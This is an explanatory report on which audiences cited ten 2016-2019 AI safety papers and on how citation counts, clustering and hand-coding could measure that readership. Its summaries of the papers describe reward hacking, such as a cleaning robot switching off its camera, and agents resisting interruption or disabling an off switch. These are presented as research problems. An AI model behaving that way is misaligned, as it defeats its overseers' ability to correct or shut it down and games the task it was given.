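# Who cited the 2016 to 2019 AI safety papers written for machine learning researchers, and why

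## Which papers are these, and whom were they written for?

AI safety is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. Much of the early writing about very advanced systems came from people outside machine learning, the field that builds programs that learn from data. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at a few universities and company laboratories restated some of these worries as machine learning problems. This report covers ten of their papers, called the core papers below. Each has Dario Amodei, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jan Leike or Laurent Orseau among its authors.

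### Rewards, and how to learn them

All ten papers rely on reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that chooses the next action based on what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The reward function is the rule that determines each reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Tasks like cleaning a table or answering email have no ready-made score, so a person has to write a reward function, and people write them badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again.

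One way round this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in the simple version. The robot may adopt the person's goal as its own, so that after watching someone fetch coffee it tries to get coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot other useful things, such as where the spare beans are. Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. They proved that acting as if the robot were not there is generally not the human's best strategy.

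Another way is to ask people what they like. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent at work and asked which they preferred. They used the answers to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score or rank a system's behaviour. If R1 and R2 are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)). The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the model's predictions as its reward, while people make new comparisons that are used to correct the model. Most of the standard tasks they tried took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Training a system against a reward model fitted to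 human judgements is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Two later core papers build directly on this. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, turned the method into a research programme, proposing that agents trained this way could help people judge the next agent on tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and seven co-authors, applied the method to text. The method needed little data to steer the style of a passage, but on summarisation it produced what the paper called "smart copiers".

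### The other core papers

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would let a person turn it off. Suppose the robot believes an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits for permission, and the human stops it whenever the action is bad, the average is 5. A robot unsure of what the human wants therefore gains by leaving the switch alone, provided the human chooses well. A robot certain of its goal gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, and it has a reason to disable the switch if it expects the human to make mistakes.

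*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addressed the same worry by studying learning algorithms. An agent that people keep interrupting may learn to avoid interruption, or to seek it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard algorithm, Q-learning, already avoids this problem and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change to do so.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) returned to the Berkeley group's earlier topic of badly written rewards. In its example, an engineer named Alice trains a robot on grass and dirt, and her reward function leaves out lava because she never thought of it. The robot drives into the lava if it takes the function literally, but avoids it if it treats the function as evidence of what Alice meant, given the terrain she had in mind.

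*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds, none larger than ten squares by ten, for eight safety problems. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers actually wanted. Two then-recent agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score in the worlds where the two differ.

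Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, expecting that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. Letting the debaters choose the six pixels the judge saw raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the first paper in the table, is the best known of the ten. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorts them by where the design goes wrong.

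| Core paper | Authors and institutions | Where it appeared | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, Schulman, Mané (Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley, OpenAI) | Preprint, June 2016 | Five kinds of accident in machine learning are ready for experiments. |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel, Russell (Berkeley) | NIPS 2016 | Human and robot share a reward that only the human knows. |
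| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | Orseau, Armstrong (DeepMind, Oxford, MIRI) | UAI 2016 | Some learning algorithms do not learn to resist interruption. |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel, Russell (Berkeley; Abbeel also OpenAI) | Preprint, November 2016 | Uncertainty about human wishes gives a robot a reason to accept shutdown. |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg, Amodei (OpenAI, DeepMind) | NIPS 2017 | Comparisons of short clips can replace a written reward function. |
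| *Inverse Reward Design* | Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel, Russell, Dragan (Berkeley; Abbeel also OpenAI) | NIPS 2017 | A written reward is evidence about the designer's real goal. |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Leike, Martic, Krakovna, Ortega, Everitt, Lefrancq, Orseau, Legg (DeepMind; Everitt also Australian National University) | Preprint, November 2017 | Eight safety problems become small test worlds with open-source code. |
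| *AI safety via debate* | Irving, Christiano, Amodei (OpenAI) | Preprint, May 2018 | A human judges a debate between two AI systems. |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | Leike, Krueger, Everitt, Martic, Maini, Legg (DeepMind; Krueger an intern from Mila) | Preprint, November 2018 | Learned rewards could extend to tasks that people cannot judge unaided. |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu, Brown, Radford, Amodei, Christiano, Irving (OpenAI) | Preprint, September 2019 | Human comparisons train a language model. |

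NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS, is a leading machine learning conference. UAI is the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

### The five concrete problems

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Later papers borrow the names so often that they are worth having in one place:

1. Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the straight path is faster and nobody told it that vases matter.
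2. Avoiding reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its camera.
3. Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the owner about every object.
4. Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping, though not with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

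Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the objective is right but impractical to check often. Safe exploration and distributional shift are problems that arise in learning even when the objective is right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledged that these last two already had a sizeable literature in 2016, but found much less on side effects and reward hacking.

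### Whom the authors hoped to reach

Amodei and his co-authors wrote for people who already did machine learning. They argued that researchers can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They distinguished their work from that of a "futurist community", in which they included MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, saying those groups had done little with modern machine learning. They suggested experiments for each of the five problems they described.

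*Concrete AI safety problems*, OpenAI's announcement of 21 June 2016, acknowledges more openly that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman, who wrote it, hoped the paper it announced would draw more people into the work, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

Amodei explained himself at more length that summer in a conversation with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), published for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technology, records the conversation. Amodei had found two bodies of writing: a scattered technical literature whose parts hardly referred to one another, and the long-range thinking of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He wanted the "middle space" between them, meaning systems that people were already building or would build within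 a few years.

Amodei also described the reception as extremely positive. Even Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk, had praised the paper in the press. Amodei credited the paper's concreteness, since researchers could now see how to write a paper on the subject. He thought people worried about long-term risk liked it too because they could read their own scenarios as extreme cases of the five problems. He was describing his own paper ten weeks after it came out, so his account is good evidence of the audience he intended but weak evidence of whom the paper reached.

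The other core papers were not all written for the same readers. In the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues appeal to humanity's long-term future alongside self-driving cars and personal assistants. Leike and colleagues present the gridworlds as a benchmark and point to what standard image collections did for computer vision, but they say they chose the problems with very powerful agents in mind. Christiano and colleagues give the safety motive two sentences in their introduction and spend the rest of it on making reinforcement learning work without a written reward. A reader with no interest in safety could use that paper from start to finish. It is harder to imagine such a reader doing the same with the reward modeling paper, in which Leike and colleagues present their programme as an answer to problems from the AI safety literature and trace its history back to Isaac Asimov's laws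 of robotics.

The publicity for *Safely Interruptible Agents* went to two audiences. The Future of Humanity Institute stressed the partnership with DeepMind and the prestige of the conference, while MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described Armstrong to MIRI's followers as a MIRI research associate.

### Five possible audiences

These statements suggest five groups who might have taken the papers up:

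- Mainstream machine learning: researchers who publish at general conferences such as NeurIPS and mainly want learning systems to perform better or to understand them better.
- Robotics: people who build and control machines that act in the physical world, including those who study how humans and robots work together.
- Robustness research: work on systems that fail under deliberate attack or on data unlike their training data.
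- Fairness research: work on bias, accountability and the present harms of automated decisions, often grouped under AI ethics.
- The safety community: researchers and organisations whose stated motive is the safety of advanced AI.

The groups overlap, partly because they are defined in different ways. Robotics researchers are defined by what they build, fairness researchers by the problem they study, and members of the safety community by why they do their work. Stuart Russell, an author of three core papers, co-wrote a standard AI textbook and directs a Berkeley centre devoted to AI safety. Amodei came to the subject through speech recognition, where he had seen a robustness problem. Systems that did well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers failed on accents and noise.

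A single failure can also belong to several groups. When Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas, Amodei told Baum this was distributional shift, because the training data had consisted largely of white faces. A fairness researcher would call it bias. So anyone who counts citing papers by audience has to decide whether one paper can count towards two audiences, and that decision will affect each audience's share.

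Researchers still cite the core papers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to the gridworlds with agents built on language models, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) takes up the debate proposal. The first came out of an AI safety research programme and the second out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, however, work at a statistics department in Dublin and an AI institute in Lugano. Their paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proves again that a robot must be uncertain about human wishes before it will leave its off switch alone. Three papers are too few to show which kind of reader is typical. The remaining questions are who cited the core papers and why.

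## How often were the papers cited, and what can citations show about readers?

The easiest thing to learn about a paper's audience is its rough size, which is usually estimated by counting citations. A citation index is a database of which publications cite which others. Google Scholar builds one by searching the web for scholarly documents, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, runs another called Semantic Scholar. Their totals can differ and change over time, so a citation count means little without the name of the index and the date.

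| Core paper | Citations | Index | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 3,661 | Google Scholar | about late 2025 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | about 5,000 | Google Scholar | 2026 |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 4,803 | Semantic Scholar | 2026 |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | 183 | probably Semantic Scholar | April 2026 |
| The other seven core papers | no dated total found | – | – |

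All of these figures are second-hand. A person or program copied each one from the index to another website. The 183 comes from the entry for the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The entry marks four of the 183 citations as "influential", a Semantic Scholar label, so the total probably comes from there too. The entry's author field is right, but a note further down wrongly credits the paper to the five people who wrote *Inverse Reward Design*. This mistake doesn't make the 183 wrong, but it suggests that nobody checked the entry closely.

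The totals for *Concrete Problems* and the preferences paper come from different indexes, so the table doesn't show which has more citations. Comparing papers within one index is safer. If the 183 does come from Semantic Scholar, the preferences paper has about 26 times as many citations there as *The Off-Switch Game*. The two Google Scholar figures for *Concrete Problems* show a rise of more than a third in about a year. That is possible in a field growing this fast, but some of the rise may be due to rounding, because the later figure is a round number.

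### Why the indexes disagree

One cause is duplicates. Christiano and colleagues posted the preferences paper as a preprint in June 2017 and revised it again in February 2023, more than five years after the conference version came out. Some people cite the preprint and others cite the conference paper. If an index doesn't merge the two versions, it splits the citations between two records. Citing papers can also be duplicated. If a later paper exists as both a preprint and a journal article, and the index doesn't merge them, its citation is counted twice.

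*The Off-Switch Game* appeared as a preprint in 2016, a workshop paper in February 2017 and a paper at IJCAI, a large AI conference, later that year. Researchr, a computer science bibliography, lists the workshop version separately and shows no citations for it, so someone who looked only there would conclude that nobody had cited the paper.

Indexes also differ in what they cover. Google Scholar includes theses, technical reports and documents on personal web pages that a more selective index leaves out. Both leave out most blogs and forum posts. For example, the preprint page for the paper by Amodei and colleagues lists eight blog links separately from its links to the citation services.

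The safety community does a lot of its writing on blogs and forums, so an index that ignores blogs probably misses more readers there than in robotics, where people publish mainly at conferences and in journals. The choice of index can therefore change each audience's apparent share of the citations as well as the total. Riedel and Deibel built a database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a large scale. It contains about 360 conventional papers and reports that safety-focused organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, and about 570 other items, including blog posts, older work and research from other organisations. One explanation they considered for the drop in technical safety papers from 2019 to 2020 was that researchers had moved to blog posts, but they couldn't confirm it.

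Jan Leike, an author of three core papers, is an extreme case. Rankless' *Jan Leike* (2026), a profile page that draws on the open database OpenAlex, lists 7,200 citations in total but only 35 "indexed" ones. The smaller number covers twelve of his papers and includes only citations from papers that are in the index and have themselves been cited. Neither Christiano nor Amodei is among the co-authors named on the page, so the preferences paper, his best-known work, is probably not one of the twelve. In that case, the 35 citations show nothing about who reads it. Rankless also warns of incomplete records, confusion between authors and late updates.

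Checking citation counts by hand can catch errors. Riedel and Deibel collected Google Scholar counts with an add-on for Zotero, a program that manages references, and filled in the missing ones themselves. In a couple of cases they noticed that the add-on had confused two papers and corrected the count. Their method gave them totals but no dates for the individual citations, so it couldn't show when people read a paper.

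### How many citations is a lot?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has published two estimates of average citations that a paper's total can be compared with. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022 and gives an average of 33 citations for AI safety articles, against 16 for AI articles overall. *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023 and gives 28 against 16. On the newer figures, the average safety article gets 1.75 times as many citations as the average AI article.

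ETO defines safety very broadly. It trained a model to pick out articles on "AI safety, security, and related concerns", and it warns that the model sometimes picks the wrong ones. Prominent topics in the earlier analysis included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias, much of which counts as robustness or fairness research in this report. The higher average is for this wide group of topics, so it doesn't show that people cite work from the safety community more than other work.

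The fall from 33 to 28 is also weak evidence that interest faded, because the newer set includes a large batch of articles from 2023, which had less time to collect citations. The set may have changed in other ways too. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% between the two analyses, a large drop for periods that share five of their six years.

Even *The Off-Switch Game* has between six and seven times the average of 28 citations, and the preferences paper has about 170 times the average. These comparisons slightly overstate how well the core papers did, since most of them are older than most of the articles in ETO's set. Averages can also mislead because a few papers usually collect most of the citations, which leaves the typical article well below the average. And a list of well-known papers will naturally include papers with high counts.

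The growth of the field also raises citation totals. ETO found that the yearly number of safety articles rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, slightly more than quadrupling. If one safety article in fifty cited *Concrete Problems* in both years, its yearly citations from those articles would have quadrupled too, without the paper becoming any more popular. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, also found publications increasing from 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* appeared, and assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. A rise in the paper's citations could mean that it drew people into the field, or that the field grew for other reasons and brought it more readers.

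### What the total leaves out

Each citing paper adds one to a citation count, however much it depends on the work it cites. A paper on robot grasping might cite *Concrete Problems* in its first paragraph for the point that badly designed machines can cause accidents. This is a passing citation, one given as background or motivation, on which the method and results don't depend. A paper that tests a new learning algorithm on the AI safety gridworlds, by contrast, would have no results without them.

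*What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of studies published between 2006 and 2018, concluded that people cite for both scientific and non-scientific reasons and that only a small percentage of citations are influential. Identifying the influential ones requires examining the citation context, the sentence or passage in which the citing paper mentions the earlier work. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes several schemes for classifying these passages by the citation's purpose.

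Machines can do some of the sorting. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) asked researchers which references in their own papers had influenced them, then trained a standard classifier to predict their answers from measurable features of each pairing of paper and reference. The researchers' answers are good labels because authors know best why they included a reference. But authors forget, and some would rather credit a famous paper than the obscure one they relied on.

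Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label rests on similar work by Marco Valenzuela, Vu Ha and Oren Etzioni, who wanted to identify citations in which a later paper uses or extends an earlier one. The label applies to four of the 183 citations of *The Off-Switch Game*, or about 2%. Perhaps most people who cite the paper only mention its argument. Or a classifier that looks for reuse may do badly with a paper whose main contribution is an argument, since there is no code or dataset to reuse. Reading the 183 passages would show which explanation is right and would take a few days.

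Riedel and Deibel write that citations are at best "a measure of the amount of discussion about a paper", and that the most discussed papers are not necessarily the most important. They also noticed that papers on the edge of their subject, such as those close to self-driving cars or to interpretability (the study of how a trained model works inside), have wider audiences and can dominate the citation counts.

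Even if all of the roughly 360 papers from safety organisations in their database cited *Concrete Problems*, they would make up only about 7% of 5,000 citations. The safety community has published a great deal since 2020, so its share could be higher today. But the small organisations of the early years citing one another can't easily explain a total in the thousands.

Citations are evidence of what people who publish chose to put in their reference lists. Many readers never appear in a citation index. An engineer may build a reward model from the preferences paper and publish nothing, and a civil servant may read *Concrete Problems* before drafting a policy. A citation can also come from someone who copied the reference from another paper without reading the cited one.

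### Reading a sample of the citing papers

The most direct way to find out who those people are is to take a sample of the citing papers and read them. Researchers call this hand-coding, because a person gives each paper a code, or label. For one core paper it would go like this:

1. Download the list of citing papers from at least one index, and merge the duplicates.
2. Draw a sample at random. The top of a Google Scholar list won't do, because it favours papers that have many citations themselves.
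3. Write a codebook that defines each audience and gives rules for awkward cases, including whether a paper can belong to two audiences.
4. Have two people label each paper separately, using its text, where it appeared and who wrote it. They should also label the citation context as passing or not.
5. Check how often the two agree, settle the disagreements and work out each audience's share.

The result depends mostly on step 3. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which studies the relationship between AI safety and AI ethics, shows how strict a codebook may need to be. It used a language model to rate how much each paper engages with the other field. Sharing a topic doesn't count, so an ethics paper that studies RLHF still gets the lowest score, 1, unless it discusses the safety field's positions or how the two fields relate.

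The same distinction matters for the core papers. A fairness researcher who uses RLHF and cites Christiano and colleagues has adopted a method, but may not have shown any interest in AI safety. A codebook with a single category for fairness papers that cite safety papers would not record this difference. Definitions also vary between studies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* counts robustness as part of AI safety, while this report treats robustness researchers as a separate audience, so shares calculated under one scheme can't be applied directly to the other.

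Researchers can use a language model to label every citing paper instead of just a sample. People still have to check some of the labels by hand, because a model that misapplies a rule will do so thousands of times. Counting words takes even less computation. *AI Safety for Everyone* ranked the terms in titles and abstracts by a score that favours words frequent in some papers but not in all of them. Applying this method to citing papers would show what they are about, but not why they cited the core paper.

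Hand-coding is the only method described here that can separate passing citations from the rest, but it can't reveal motives that authors leave out of their papers. If a researcher who worries about advanced AI writes an ordinary machine learning paper, the coder will classify it as mainstream machine learning.

### How large a sample?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose somebody draws 100 papers at random from those that cite *Concrete Problems* and finds that 20 are on robustness. The estimated share is 20%, but another 100 papers would give a slightly different answer. The usual 95% margin of error is

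1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of papers in the sample. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or about 0.08. The true share therefore plausibly lies between 12% and 28%. To bring the margin down to 5 points, turn the formula round: n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², which comes to about 246 papers. Halving the margin always takes four times as many papers.

The number of citing papers hardly affects sampling error when it is in the thousands. But *The Off-Switch Game* has only 183 citing papers, so anyone prepared to read 246 could read them all and have no sampling error.

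A 20% share might only mean that there are many robustness researchers, not that they were especially interested in the paper. Lift accounts for this by dividing an audience's share of the citing papers by its share of the whole field. If robustness makes up 10% of the field, the lift is 20 / 10 = 2, so robustness papers cite the paper at twice the field's average rate. Given the margin of error, the lift could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.8, all above the field average of 1.

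But the 10% is an estimate too. If robustness is really 15% of the field, the lift drops to about 1.3, with a range from 0.8 to 1.9. Robustness researchers could then have cited the paper less than their share of the field would predict. So the coder needs to apply the same definition of robustness to the field as to the citing papers, and to measure both over the same years. If robustness research grew faster than the rest of AI, dividing by its 2016 share of the field would overstate the lift of a paper with mostly recent citations.

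Small audiences are harder to measure. If fairness papers made up 3% of the citing papers, a random sample of 100 would have about a one in twenty chance of containing none. A coder who found none might wrongly report that fairness researchers had ignored the paper.

The margin of error also leaves out labelling mistakes. If the coder wrongly put 5% of the other 80 papers under robustness, those four papers would raise the robustness share by four percentage points. Labelling more papers by the same faulty rule wouldn't reduce this error.

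### Sorting papers by their citation links

Citation clustering lets analysts group papers without reading most of them. Each paper is a point, and each citation is a line between two points. An algorithm divides the points into research clusters, with many lines inside each cluster and few between clusters. Analysts then use the titles and common terms in each cluster to name it, for example "safe exploration" or "adversarial images". To learn who reads a core paper, they look up which clusters its citing papers fall into.

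*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a map of research clusters to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. CSET calls the term AI safety "a fuzzy catch-all" without clear boundaries, so its analysts still had to judge which clusters to include.

Clustering is useful because it can handle the hundreds of millions of articles in ETO's collection, which nobody could label by hand. A cluster map also provides the field shares needed to calculate lift, measured the same way as the shares of the citing papers.

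Citation clustering is weaker evidence of motive. An engineer working on delivery robots and a researcher worried about superintelligence may both write about safe exploration, cite the same twenty papers and be placed in the same cluster. A map that gives each paper a single cluster also hides the overlap between audiences, since a paper on fairness under distributional shift could fit in more than one. The method is also somewhat circular, because the algorithm uses citations of *Concrete Problems* to form the clusters, and each one pulls the citing papers slightly closer together. The effect is small for a paper with forty other references, but it could decide the cluster of a short paper with eight.

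Passing citations are a problem here too, because the algorithm normally gives a citation the same weight whether the citing paper built on the earlier work or mentioned it once in the introduction.

### Following who writes with whom

In a co-authorship network, each point is a researcher, and two researchers are linked if they have written a paper together. The CIRL paper has four authors and adds six links, while *AI Safety Gridworlds* has eight and adds 28. Papers with many authors would therefore dominate the network, so analysts often give each link from a paper with n authors a weight of 1/(n − 1). Each author then gets a total weight of 1 from each paper, however many people wrote it.

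The next step is to label the researchers, by employer or by the subject of their papers, and measure the share of links that stay within a group, which is called homophily. This share must be compared with the share expected by chance. If 90% of the researchers in a network belong to one group, most links will join members of that group even if people choose their co-authors at random.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) applies this method to the safety and ethics fields, using data on authors and venues from two large computer science bibliographies. It also cites *Concrete Problems*, so it is one of the awkward cases that a codebook would have to cover.

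A network of this kind records collaboration, but people read far more authors than they write with. Two groups could cite each other every week and have no link in it. The network is more useful when combined with the list of citing papers, because an analyst can then count the steps between each citing paper's authors and the core paper's authors. If most citations came from the core authors and their past co-authors, the paper's reach would be narrower than its citation total suggests.

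A short co-authorship distance from the core papers could reflect shared concerns or just a shared laboratory. Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote three core papers, is a prominent roboticist with a great many co-authors. A robotics researcher who once wrote a paper with him is one step from the core papers, but may never have thought about AI safety. Distances can also be wrong because a bibliography can merge two people with the same name or list one person as two.

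### The study that nobody has published

No published study appears to take one of the ten core papers and sort the papers citing it by audience. Riedel and Deibel, ETO, CSET, *AI Safety for Everyone* and the two studies of safety and ethics come closest, but they all select papers or clusters by subject and then describe them.

Collecting papers for their safety content is a sensible way to study the field, but a poor way to find unexpected readers. It leaves out a robotics paper that cites CIRL once and never mentions safety, or a paper on training chatbots that uses the preferences method without saying where it came from. If many mainstream researchers and roboticists used the core papers, the evidence would be in papers like these, and leaving them out would make the audience look more like the safety community than it is.

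The time required can't fully explain the gap, since one person could work through a sample of 246 papers in about 41 hours at ten minutes each. For now, the evidence on each core paper comes from clusters, yearly totals and individual citing papers, none of which shows what share of all the citations came from a given audience.

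## Who cites Concrete Problems in AI Safety?

In February 2022, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET published the study that comes closest to showing who cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted to find AI safety research on CSET's map of research clusters and see how fast it was growing. They also found which cluster *Concrete Problems* belonged to, and its authors may not have liked being grouped with the other papers there.

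### From 42 clusters to eight

The map covers preprints as well as journal and conference papers, which matters because *Concrete Problems* only ever came out as a preprint. Besides robustness and interpretability, Toner and Acharya looked for reward learning, meaning methods that let a system work out its objective, usually from people. They searched in four steps:

1. They took keywords from three overviews of the field, including a blog post by DeepMind's safety researchers. "Adversarial example" and "safe exploration" were among the robustness keywords, and "inverse reinforcement learning" and "human feedback" among those for reward learning.
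2. They kept every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. This gave them 42 clusters.
3. They read 20 to 30 recent titles from each cluster and threw out those on spelling correction, visual navigation, health records and other unrelated topics. Thirteen were left.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the thirteen, estimated the share of relevant papers, and dropped any cluster where it was below 40%.

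Eight clusters remained. They contained 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in the map's clusters made up mostly of AI research.

| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Creating and resisting adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
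| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
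| Reward learning | People who train robots by teaching and giving feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The estimates have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. For two clusters, the main text of the CSET study and its appendix give different figures. The gap between 62% and 59% is well within the margin, but the gap between 81% and 56% is too large, so one of those figures is probably a mistake. If 56% is right, the cluster contains about 340 fewer relevant papers than the main text's figure implies. Both figures are above the 40% cut-off, so the list of eight would be the same.

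The two most-cited works in the robustness clusters are early papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model fail. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), Christian Szegedy and his co-authors changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that no person would notice, and their classifier labelled it an ostrich. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the CSET study.

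The three most-cited works on reward learning are older than the core papers. The most cited is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, by Brenna Argall and three colleagues. The next two are papers on inverse reinforcement learning, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) and by Ng and Stuart Russell (2000). Abbeel and Russell later co-wrote three of the core papers, but no core paper is among the most-cited works that Toner and Acharya named in any of the three areas.

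### A ninth cluster

Toner and Acharya came across *Concrete Problems* outside the eight clusters, in a cluster of 1,268 papers that they called "a grab bag of research on different topics relating to AI futures". The most-cited work there, by a wide margin, was *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. *Concrete Problems* came second, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988).

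This cluster failed the second step of the search because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. The rest included work on the philosophy of intelligence and on public attitudes to AI. About 41% of the cluster's papers were relevant to AI safety, which would have been just enough to pass the last step.

The algorithm grouped Concrete Problems in AI Safety with the futurists, although its authors had distinguished themselves from them and written the paper for machine learning researchers. This result doesn't show that machine learning researchers ignored the paper while philosophers and futurists adopted it.

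A work can be assigned to a cluster that contains only a small share of the papers citing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 papers cite a work. Of these, 150 are in the AI futures cluster, 120 are in the largest adversarial examples cluster, and the other 730 are spread across a hundred other clusters, with no more than 20 in each. An algorithm that assigns each work to the cluster it has the most links with will choose AI futures, even though 85% of the citing papers are in other clusters. Adjusting for cluster size favors AI futures even more, since 150 papers are 12% of its 1,268, while 120 are less than 3% of the 4,406 in the adversarial examples cluster.

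Links also count in both directions, so a paper's cluster depends partly on the works it cites. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites 170. By a loose count, between 25 and 30 of them concern advanced AI and its risks, including books and papers by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several MIRI researchers. Most of the others are spread across speech recognition, causal inference, econometrics, robot control and a dozen more subjects. The links into one small cluster could easily outweigh a larger number divided among so many subjects. In that case, the paper's position partly reflects what Amodei and his co-authors read.

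The cluster's size also limits how many of the citations could have come from it. It has 1,268 papers, so at most 1,267 could cite *Concrete Problems*, and some of those came out before 2016. At least 65% of the 3,661 citations that Google Scholar had counted by about late 2025 therefore came from outside the cluster as CSET had mapped it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the citing papers didn't exist when CSET drew the map. CSET replaced that version in August 2021, before the large growth in safety publications. The new map has a cluster similar to the AI futures one, but *Concrete Problems* may or may not have moved there with the other papers from its old cluster.

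The eight clusters also don't contain everything that machine learning researchers have written about the five problems. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" off their keyword list because people use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning. They didn't search for "side effects", "reward hacking" or "calibration" either. They warned that many relevant papers were probably in other clusters, and gave the example of reward learning work in a cluster on ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

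The result suggests that the paper had unusually dense links with writing about the future of AI, at least until 2021. Looking up the clusters of the citing papers would be a better test of readership. CSET had the data to do this, but Toner and Acharya were studying something else.

### Adversarial examples came first

Robustness was the largest of the three areas, and *Concrete Problems* names robustness to distributional shift as one of its five problems. The paper may have helped the area grow. The three robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and much faster from around 2017, the year after *Concrete Problems* appeared.

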